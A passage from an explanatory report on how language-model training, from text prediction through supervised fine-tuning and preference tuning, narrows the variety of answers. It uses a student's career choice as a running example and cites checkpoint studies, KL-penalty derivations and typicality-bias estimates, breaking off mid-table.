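Claims became more varied over the three years in every model family except Qwen, with especially large gains for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most varied, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic. The top 40 pages of a Google search had 3,110, or 18.7% more, and the true gap is probably larger because the search sample was less complete. Giving models web pages to draw on made their answers more varied. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues suspect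 this is because larger models memorize more.

Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and didn't reflect the local ones more for any. This is hardly surprising, since the prompts were in English, but a user who asks in English about life in another country may miss options that people there mostly discuss in their own language.

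These results are compatible with the repetition that Jiang and colleagues found. Wright and colleagues pooled answers to 200 different prompts about each topic, while Jiang and colleagues repeated the same prompt. A model could give much the same reply every time to one wording and still produce a wide range of claims across many wordings, but most people who want advice ask in only one or two ways.

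Claims about a topic are also different from recommendations. A newer model might give far more information about apprenticeships than its predecessor, including what they pay and how to apply, but still not suggest one to a student with good marks. Wright and colleagues' method could measure recommendations if researchers replaced the topics with personal questions and counted recommended options instead of claims.

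## At which stage of training are uncommon answers lost?

Some developers of open models release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage of training. Researchers can compare these to see when the answers become less varied. In most comparisons, variety drops most during supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning usually reduces it further. Text prediction, which comes before both, doesn't remove rare answers by itself.

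### What text prediction rewards

A base model learns by minimizing cross-entropy loss. At each point in the training text, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, 3.0 if it gave 5%, and 6.9 if it gave 0.1%.

To see what this does to rare answers, treat each recommendation to the student as a single token. Let p(a) be the share of answer a in the training text and q(a) the model's probability for it. The average loss is then

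−Σ p(a) ln q(a) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)].

The model can't change the entropy of the data, −Σ p(a) ln p(a). It can lower the loss only by reducing the other sum, the KL divergence from the data to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every answer. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the shares in the data, including those of rare answers. The table gives the loss for three models when the text recommends the four options 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time.

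| Model | Computer science | Mechanical engineering | Economics | Apprenticeship | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the text | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 1.14 |
| Suppresses only the apprenticeship | 52.6% | 31.5% | 15.8% | 0.1% | 1.29 |
| Collapsed | 97% | 2% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 2.24 |

If a model gave the apprenticeship zero probability, its loss would become infinite as soon as one text recommended it. But underestimating the probability at 0.1% would raise the average loss only slightly, because texts rarely recommend the option. A base model whose loss is still some way above the minimum could therefore be badly wrong about the probabilities of several rare answers.

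### Frequent in text, or suitable?

If an apprenticeship would be best for 10% of students with good marks, but only 2% of online replies to such students suggest one, a model that predicts those replies perfectly will still give that suggestion a probability of 2%.

Word frequency in text can't fully explain what today's assistants say, though. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", repeating each prompt eight times. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 63% of replies. If the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in text, it would have made up 12%. The models' most common answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", for example, but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables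 named. Word counts are a rough measure of how people answer a question, however, because most uses of "potato" are not replies to a request for a vegetable.

A comparison with people avoids that problem. For 20 of the categories, Parikh had records of the first answer that American undergraduates gave around 2004. The most common answer made up 36% of the students' replies and 69% of the models'. Oak was the first tree named by 31% of students and in 95% of model replies. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model replies. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were listing as many examples as they could and were a narrow group. A broader population would probably vary more, which would widen the gap.

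Sampling accounts for some of the loss. At a temperature of 0.6, a common setting, the apprenticeship's 5% would shrink to 1.4% if the software applied the temperature to whole recommendations. Sampling happens after training and doesn't change the model's probabilities, so it can't explain differences between checkpoints sampled at the same temperature.

### One answer to each question

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as text prediction, but on far fewer examples, and usually with one answer for each prompt. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) write in *SED-SFT* that it often induces mode collapse, though the loss itself doesn't require this. If the examples include a thousand similar questions from students, each with a single answer, and 50 of those answers recommend an apprenticeship, the loss is lowest when the model gives the apprenticeship a 5% probability, as in text prediction. If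 one careful author wrote all thousand answers and always recommended computer science, the loss would be lowest when the model always recommended it too.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions whose answers all came from one OpenAI model, and then had each model write stories and respond to short prompts. Overlap in wording between replies to the same prompt rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. On the short prompts, overlap for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 12.7 to 44.5 on a 100-point scale, while its quality score rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5. The exception was a Qwen model that had already been through post-training.

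They suggest two causes. The model may neglect patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data, and it may forget variety it learned as a base model. They found that a loss giving more weight to poorly predicted examples reduced the overlap to 29.3 for the same Mistral model, and that one designed to limit forgetting reduced it to 27.7. These results fit their explanation but don't prove it, since almost any change that makes a model less confident will reduce overlap.

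Training on several answers to each prompt can help preserve uncommon advice only if the answers recommend different things. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes training on several reference answers that mean the same thing in different words, which suits its purpose of detecting factual errors. In the student's case, this method would teach a model many ways to word a recommendation of computer science, without teaching it to suggest other subjects.

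### Measuring variety in Olmo 3

The most detailed account of the stages comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model:

- The Think line has three checkpoints, taken after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked-out answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
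- The Instruct line has the same three stages, but its SFT began from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources, without written reasoning.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO.

Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The prompts came from 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. For models that write out their reasoning, the researchers compared only the final answers.

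Their main measure is embedding distance, which is one minus the average cosine similarity of all pairs of answers, so a higher figure means more variety. They also used the Vendi score, a version of the effective number of options that needs no labels. To calculate it, they divided a table of the similarities between all 16 answers by 16 and found the eigenvalues λ of the result, which act as the shares of distinct themes. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), the formula used earlier for the metaphors with λ in place of p.

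Suppose 8 of the 16 answers recommend computer science and the other 8 recommend an apprenticeship, with identical answers within each group and nothing in common between the groups. The Vendi score is 2 and the embedding distance is 0.53. If 15 answers recommend computer science and one recommends an apprenticeship, the score is 1.26 and the distance is 0.125. A single rare answer therefore raises both measures only slightly, and the shared wording of real replies would make the increase even smaller.

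Another model scored pairs of answers for contradiction, where 0 means the answers imply one another, 1 means they are neutral, and anything above 1 means they contradict each other on balance. This measure comes closer to what matters in advice than embedding distance does. The researchers also counted distinct words and phrases, to separate variety of wording from variety of content.

### The losses by stage

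The table gives the changes in embedding distance as percentages of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models, but wording often became more varied. On the story prompts, the Think line's score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning the stories themselves became more similar.

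Variety increased during the Instruct line's SFT stage, even though the model ended it with 38% less than the base model. The stage began from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62%, so the model went from 38% of the base model's variety to 62%. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on broader data apparently restored some of what the first round had removed. Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider range of sources, though the two datasets also differed in other ways, including their written reasoning and examples of software use.

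DPO then removed 23% in the Instruct line and only 4% in the Think line. The Think model had little variety left to lose, so its smaller drop doesn't show that DPO affects reasoning models less. The two lines ended up at nearly the same level, so measuring only the finished models would not have shown that the losses came at different stages.

Preference tuning may still have contributed indirectly to the Think result. The teacher models that wrote the SFT answers had been through post-training of their own, and a student model that imitates them inherits whatever narrowing they had. The table shows the stage at which Olmo 3 lost its variety, but not which method first removed an answer from the teachers.

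The RL-Zero models, at 93%, kept the base model's variety partly because they stayed close to it in other respects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the Think and Instruct models. The stage that preserves variety has therefore not yet produced a usable adviser.

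### Do other studies agree?

Parikh also tested checkpoints and found the largest increase in common answers after SFT. In a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo, the share of replies that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% for the base model to 54% after SFT. It was 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3, another open model, the share rose from 5% to 22% after SFT, then fell to 19% after DPO and 18% after reinforcement learning.

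Some of the change in that first step comes from the model learning to answer the question. To exclude this effect, Parikh compared the probabilities each base model gave to about six of the most common answers in every category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance, and SFT didn't raise that share. In the larger Olmo model, SFT did raise the favourite's probability relative to the other candidates, from 44% to 58%. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened existing preferences more than it created new ones.

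At least one answer, "serendipity", was an exception. The 105 models chose it 46% of the time when asked to "pick a word". The larger Olmo base model never produced it in 199 valid attempts. After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%, even though the word appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. DPO then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%, so later training can weaken a favourite that SFT introduced.

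*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that the effect of each training stage on story writing varied with model size in the older Olmo 2. It measures the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens a model effectively chooses among. In a separate comparison of training methods, two forms of preference tuning lowered the branching factor by about the same amount, from 2.35 after SFT to 2.17 with DPO and 2.19 with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF.

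Preference tuning also makes models more like one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 and found that the models' answers continued to converge during preference tuning, after SFT. They became closer in overall meaning, matched more closely sentence by sentence and shared more words, though some differences in form grew. Preference tuning could therefore make a second opinion from another model less useful, even if it removes little variety from each model's own answers.

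Which training stage removes the most variety depends on the data and on what the researchers count. SFT on answers from two teacher models with a narrow range can remove most of the variety before preference tuning begins, while a broader SFT dataset leaves more for preference tuning to remove.

### Does hiding the reasoning help?

Reasoning in writing might lead a model to the conventional answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, so they answered at once. On contested questions, embedding distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, not in the format of its answers.

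The claim that variety didn't recover on any task is too strong. On summaries of Reddit posts, distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse. A judge had preferred them to human-written ones 38% of the time, and this fell to 13%. Summaries of news articles changed in the same way, but by less. Much of the added variety probably came from bad summaries, so the exception offers little hope, though it does show that variety can rise while quality falls.

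Reasoning seems to matter more for one-word answers. Parikh could turn it off in 25 models, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. On average, turning it off made an answer about a third less likely to be one that the other models gave. These were different models on a much simpler task, and nobody has run the same test on recommendations. Even if turning reasoning off made the model suggest an apprenticeship again, it might not be worth doing, because someone choosing a degree presumably wants the model to think about the choice.

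Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem on their own, but the only such change they tested on the tuned models was hiding the reasoning. They didn't test asking for a list, supplying facts about a user or requesting an unusual option.

### Removing mistakes or narrowing good answers

A less varied model may be better. If a base model solves a problem correctly half the time and makes a different mistake each time it fails, training it to answer correctly will make its answers more alike by removing the mistakes.

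To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured embedding distance among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If distance falls among all the answers but not among the correct ones, training has removed errors. If it also falls among the correct ones, the model has lost good ways of answering.

The share of lost variety that came from narrowing among correct answers differed greatly by task. It was less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether text meets stated requirements, such as a particular format. IFEval leaves the model free to write almost anything within the rules, so it is the closest of the six tasks to open-ended advice. The Think models also kept more variety among their correct answers than the Instruct models did, although they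 had lost more at SFT.

Answers to contested questions lost more variety than most. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes many about values, embedding distance fell by 78% in both the Instruct and Think lines, and the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6. A contradiction score above 1 means that a model's answers contradict one another on balance. The base model scored 1.09, the Instruct model 0.95 and the Think model 1.04. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the Think model still offered different points of view or was inconsistent.

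Nobody can mark these answers right or wrong, so the method for separating errors from good alternatives doesn't apply. A judge model preferred the finished models' replies to the base model's more than 90% of the time, which suggests that many of the lost replies were poor but doesn't show how many were good. Advice has the same difficulty. Kumar and colleagues had human replies for comparison when they found that Olmo-3-7B rarely challenged people who described a problem. Embedding distance alone would have shown only that the model's replies were similar to one another, and a model that had stopped giving reckless advice could have received the same score.

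Results on another task, TruthfulQA, hint at what happens when the popular answer is wrong, since many people answer its questions with a misconception. Accuracy on the first attempt changed little, from 10.0% for the base model to 8.6% for the finished Think model and 8.1% for the finished Instruct model. But the share of questions with at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% to 19.3% and 19.6%, respectively. On GSM8K, where the models' most common answer was usually correct, nearly all the models produced the right answer at least once for 94% to 97% of questions, both before and after training.

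So repeated sampling became less useful specifically when the right answer was uncommon. A student who would do best in an apprenticeship faces a similar problem, but it is harder to correct. A developer can correct a misconception once because the truth is the same for everyone who asks, but no single correction would work for all students when an apprenticeship is right for some and wrong for most.

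### When answers vary too much

A model can also be more varied than the people it is supposed to imitate. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same. It equals Σ p², where p is each option's share of the answers. For the student's question, it is 36.5% for the well-spread model and 94.1% for the collapsed one.

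The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the target population's. When R is 1, the model's answers vary as much as the population's. Above 1, the model has collapsed, and below 1, its answers are too varied, or over-dispersed. If the well-spread answers are the target, the collapsed model has an R of 2.6.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's and the target's collision probabilities can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. That divergence is the avoidable part of the cross-entropy loss, so as training brings the loss toward its minimum, the model's variety has to approach the target's. This guarantee is useful for one-word answers, but in a long reply the avoidable loss adds up over all the tokens. Once the total reaches 1, the bound rules nothing out, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

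With limited data, the error can go in either direction. Averaged over many training runs, R equals 1 plus three terms, each divided by the target's collision probability:

- Variance, which measures how much the trained models differ from run to run, always pushes R up. If the true split is 50–50 and two runs learn 60–40 and 40–60, they are right on average, but each repeats itself 52% of the time instead of 50%.
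- Squared bias, the size of the average error, also pushes R up.
- Alignment is positive if the average error adds probability to answers that are already common, and negative if it takes probability from them. A model that starts out nearly random and has seen little data hasn't learned which answers are common, so its alignment term can be negative enough to make it over-dispersed.

The researchers confirmed this on artificial languages with known probabilities, training 10,000 small models for each. They then trained four small instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, on real people's answers to three large surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt contained a survey question and a description of a demographic group, and each training example contained one respondent's answer.

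Before this training, three of the models had a typical R between 1.61 and 2.92, meaning their answers had roughly a third to two thirds of the variety of real respondents' answers. The smaller Qwen model was already close to 1. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on only a little data could reduce variety at first. On the General Social Survey, the smaller Qwen model's R rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered.

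On programming problems, R initially ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models started above 1, meaning their programs were more varied than people's, and the two Gemma models started below it. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four toward 1.

These results are evidence against the idea that supervised fine-tuning inherently destroys variety. They are consistent with the Olmo 3 and Alpaca results if the variety of answers in the training data is what matters. Thousands of respondents answered the same survey questions in different ways, and the model learned that range of answers. By comparison, Olmo's Think line learned from two teachers, and Alpaca's answers came from one. The survey models had also been through post-training before the experiment, so their earlier narrowing wasn't permanent.

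A model can have a good R and still lose a rare option. In the table at the start of this section, the model that suppresses only the apprenticeship has an R of 1.10, just inside the same 10% margin, although it mentions the apprenticeship a fiftieth as often as it should. A stricter measure, the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match, wouldn't reveal the loss either. That share is 5% for this model, which is lower than the 6% to 11% typical of the survey models after full training.

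The training target also matters. The survey models learned to answer as people do, which is the aim when simulating a survey. A model trained on the choices of thousands of students would learn how many take apprenticeships, and if schools seldom mention apprenticeships to students with good marks, its predictions would reflect that too. Training a model to give advice requires examples of which option suited whom, and those are much harder to collect than survey answers.

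Skobelev and colleagues distinguish errors that come from having too few examples, which more data of the right kind can shrink, from a gap that the training objective itself creates. Preference tuning trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, so even with unlimited data, its ideal result need not match the range of answers in any population and may be much narrower.

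## Why does preference tuning amplify the majority's choice?

Preference tuning rewards a model for giving the answers that raters prefer. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, a model that always gives the first answer scores higher than one that gives it 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. Only the KL penalty counteracts this, and developers usually keep it weak.

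### From comparisons to rewards

To turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer y a number r(y), the reward, and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

p = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

The odds, p/(1 − p), equal exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds. If raters split evenly, the gap is zero. If 60% prefer A, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If 80% prefer A, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.386.

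The gap reflects how many raters preferred A, but not why the others disagreed. They may have misread the answers or correctly judged what would suit them.

### From rewards to probabilities

RLHF then looks for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. If π(y) is the trained model's probability of answer y and π₀(y) is the reference model's, the quantity to maximize is

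J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π₀(y)].

The solution is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into J cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

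J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π*(y)].

The remaining sum is a KL divergence, so it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. Since Z doesn't depend on π, J is highest at π*. DPO has the same solution. In a lecture on RLHF, Lambert calls this solution the "reward-tilted reference" and notes that the result holds only when training includes the KL penalty.

Comparing two answers removes Z, and the Bradley–Terry odds can replace the rewards:

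π*(A)/π*(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

Suppose the model is equally likely to give A or B before tuning, 60% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. Tuning raises the raters' odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, which is 57.7, so the model then gives A in 98.3% of its responses.

If B's reward is set to zero, a model that matched the raters' 60–40 split would have a J of 0.241. Always giving A would raise J to 0.336, and giving A 98.3% of the time raises it to its maximum of 0.338. The penalty therefore preserves B in only 1.7% of answers.

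| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β. They also extend the result to more than two answers, provided the raters' choices fit a generalized Bradley–Terry model. For each answer, p then becomes the share of raters who like it best. If 60% of raters liked A best, 30% B and 10% C, and the reference model gave all three equally often, C would make up 2% of answers at a β of 0.5, as in the earlier example with squared shares. At a β of 0.1, C would appear about once in 60 million answers.

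Amplifying the majority's choice can also remove mistakes. Slocum and colleagues point to a widely used set of comparisons in which raters disagree 37% of the time, apparently in large part through random error. Giving the majority extra weight then cancels out the errors. But when students disagree about which course suits them, the minority may be right about themselves, and giving the majority extra weight then removes a good option.

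The formula describes where perfect training would end, and real training seems to stop well short of it. In Parikh's test of the larger Olmo model, DPO raised the share of common one-word answers only slightly. Developers train for a limited time, and raters may never have compared many of the alternatives. So the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### Is the KL penalty to blame?

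Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, because it does two jobs with one weight. The penalty can be split as follows:

−KL = −Σ π(y) ln π(y) + Σ π(y) ln π₀(y).

The coefficient β sets the weight of two rewards, one for variety in the trained model's answers, measured by their entropy, and one for answers that the reference model considers likely. A developer who lowers β so that the model can improve on the reference also lowers the reward for variety.

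Suppose the reference model recommends computer science ten times as often as an apprenticeship, but 60% of raters prefer the apprenticeship. Between these two options, the apprenticeship's share would be 13% at β = 1, because the reference model's tendency still outweighs the raters' preference, and 85% at β = 0.1. To match the raters' split on every question, a developer would need to control the two parts separately, as Slocum and colleagues propose.

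Slocum and colleagues prove that majority answers exceed their population share. This holds for a β below 1 when the answers start equally likely, but as this example shows, a reference model that strongly favors the minority answer can outweigh the raters. They also suggest that a model would nearly always choose one of two synonyms even if raters had no strong preference between them. By their formula, however, an exactly even split would leave the reference ratio unchanged, and a 51–49 split at β = 0.1 would produce only 60–40.

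*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty opposes. This seems more accurate than blaming the penalty, because without it the best solution would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Slocum and colleagues have identified why the penalty protects variety so poorly, but not what drives the model toward one answer.

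*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does the solution, because exp(r/β) is never zero. The proof is correct, but under this definition an answer that appears once in 60 million replies is still preserved.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the objective itself specifies a narrow range of answers, so better data, more computing power or perfect optimization wouldn't help. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If two answers are equally likely before tuning and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

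Their other main result is that two answers with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If raters considered computer science and an apprenticeship equally good suggestions, preference tuning would leave a ten-to-one ratio between them unchanged. An option that had become rare during supervised fine-tuning would stay rare, even if raters considered it just as good.

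To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favored. Their theorem predicts that the ideal solution would keep the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the training process itself must have narrowed the outputs further.

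Other researchers blame the direction in which training measures the KL divergence. The usual "reverse" direction averages over the trained model's own answers, so it penalizes giving answers that are unlikely under the target more than missing some of the likely ones. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leads models to concentrate on some of the target's high-probability regions. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also criticizes the focus on reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model can match its target in either direction, and that either direction can produce a narrow or varied target, depending on β, the rewards and the reference model.

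GX-Chen and colleagues describe the target, and Kruszewski and colleagues describe how a model can fall short of it, so their positions are compatible. A model could miss a good option for both reasons, but changing the direction would help only with the second.

GX-Chen and colleagues also calculate when a rarer answer becomes more likely than a more common one. This happens when β falls below the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the reference ratio. In the example where 60% of raters prefer the apprenticeship, the threshold is 0.405/ln 10, or about 0.18. A weak KL penalty can therefore let a rare option become the more likely answer if most raters prefer it. Preference tuning amplifies the choice of the majority of raters, which may differ from the most common answer in the training text.

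### When raters prefer the familiar

Raters may also favor common answers because they are common. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and consider it a fundamental cause of mode collapse. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like things they have seen before and find text more convincing when it is easy to process.

To describe the bias mathematically, Zhang and colleagues use the reference model's probability as a measure of how typical an answer is. They split the reward into the answer's real usefulness, u(y), and a bonus for typicality with weight α:

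r(y) = u(y) + α ln π₀(y).

They also include a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out. Putting this reward into the solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(u(y)/β) × exp((α/β) ln π₀(y)) = π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

If α is positive, the exponent on the reference probability is greater than one. Among equally useful answers, the model's distribution is the reference distribution raised to that power, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With α and β both at 0.1, the exponent is 2, so a ten-to-one ratio between two answers becomes a hundred to one. Without the bias (α = 0), the ratio would stay at ten to one.

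Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt in which both answers had the same correctness rating, and tested whether people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. They measured typicality as an answer's average log-probability per token under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised an answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. Across all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for correctness, α was 0.46 to 0.49.

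Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or length, which raters may have good reasons to care about. If clear writing is also more predictable, some of the estimated bias is really a preference for clarity. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in four more datasets, where the preferred answer was more probable in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. But those comparisons didn't match answers for correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

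It's also hard to say how much typicality bias affects recommendations. The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. Suppose the reference model makes "computer science" ten times as likely as "apprenticeship", and β is 0.1. If each answer were a single token, an α of 0.57 would raise the ratio to the power of 6.7, from ten to about five million. In a 200-token reply whose other words are equally predictable, the tenfold difference hardly changes the average. The exponent would be 1 + 0.57/(200 × 0.1), or about 1.03, and the ratio would grow only to 10.7.

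The estimate comes from ordinary replies, so the smaller effect is probably more realistic if raters respond to how familiar the text is overall. The effect could be much larger if they respond mainly to how familiar the recommendation is. For example, a rater might find a clear case for an apprenticeship odd because few people recommend one to students with good marks. Testing this would require pairs of replies that differ only in what they recommend.

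Features other than typicality can also distort rewards. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models favor the writing styles of particular model families, so a model can receive higher rewards without giving better answers. The same exponential applies to any such bias, and even a small one can determine which of two good recommendations the model favors.

More comparisons wouldn't necessarily help, because a reward model that perfectly predicts raters' choices can still carry their typicality bias, as Skobelev and colleagues point out. Comparisons alone also can't fully separate bias from quality. According to *BA-DPO* (2026), developers have to declare which features count as bias, and this is a value judgment that should involve the people affected. For example, someone has to decide whether a preference for common careers is a bias or sensible caution.

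### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations mostly concern different parts of the same formula. Typicality bias affects the reward gap, β determines how strongly the model responds to that gap, and the reference model sets the starting ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as worsening the algorithmic causes. The dispute is over how much each part contributes, and therefore what developers should change.

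The table shows where the predictions differ. It gives computer science's share of recommendations when the reference model recommends it ten times as often as an apprenticeship and β is 0.1. The right-hand column adds a typicality bias of α = 0.1, applied to the recommendation as a whole.

| How raters would split without typicality bias | Share without the bias | Share with the bias |
|---|---|---|
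| Evenly | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 60% for the apprenticeship | 14.8% | 63.4% |
| 60% for computer science | 99.8% | 99.98% |

When most raters would prefer the common answer anyway, the model collapses with or without the bias, so its collapse is poor evidence for either explanation. The best test cases are equally good recommendations, or unusual ones that most people would prefer on their merits.

Developers could also run an experiment that changes only the comparisons. They could train one copy of a model on the raters' actual choices and another on pairs selected so that the more typical answer wins half the time. If the second copy kept much more variety, typicality bias would be an important cause. They could train a third copy on choices made by coin flip. Any consistent narrowing in that copy would come from the training process, since the choices would contain no preference. Repeating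 the experiment with several values of β would show whether real training follows the predicted exponential.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) provide some indirect evidence. They had successive checkpoints of two open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories for ten prompts, and measured how predictable each story was to the other family's base model. After SFT, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token than the base model's, and Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising. After DPO, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%.

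So preference tuning didn't make the stories more predictable to an outside model, though it should have if the typicality bias were strong. Zephyr's result is especially hard for Zhang and colleagues to explain, because its DPO stage used UltraFeedback, where they had found that the more typical answers tended to win. But the range of plots can change even if average predictability doesn't, and ten story prompts are weak evidence about career advice.

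A different measure does show a change during DPO. Nik Khah and Bahreini compared how predictable each story was to the family's final model and to its base model. By this comparison, OLMo-2's DPO stories were considerably more predictable to the final model than its SFT stories were, although neither scoring model had written them. This could mean that preference tuning moves a model toward a house style rather than toward what is most common in ordinary text.

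Nik Khah and Bahreini also used the checkpoints as judges. AI models now supply many of the comparisons for preference tuning, so if training made judges prefer predictable writing, each generation of models could make the next one's writing less varied. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge was estimated to favor the more predictable one by even one percentage point more than its base model did. The study was small, and an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair remains possible. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

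### Raters who want different things

So far we have assumed that a given answer is equally useful to everyone, which is rarely true of advice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's income is a typical example.

In one hypothetical example, a company's chatbot helps students apply to college and learns from customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less often, which saves most users a little time but could stop poorer students from finding out how to pay for college.

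Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of raters are high-income, 20% are low-income, and all of them compare three replies about paying for college. The table shows each reply's benefit to the two groups and its average win rate against the other two replies.

| Reply recommends | Benefit to high-income students | Benefit to low-income students | Average benefit | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
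| Private scholarships | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 80% |
| Saving on living costs | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
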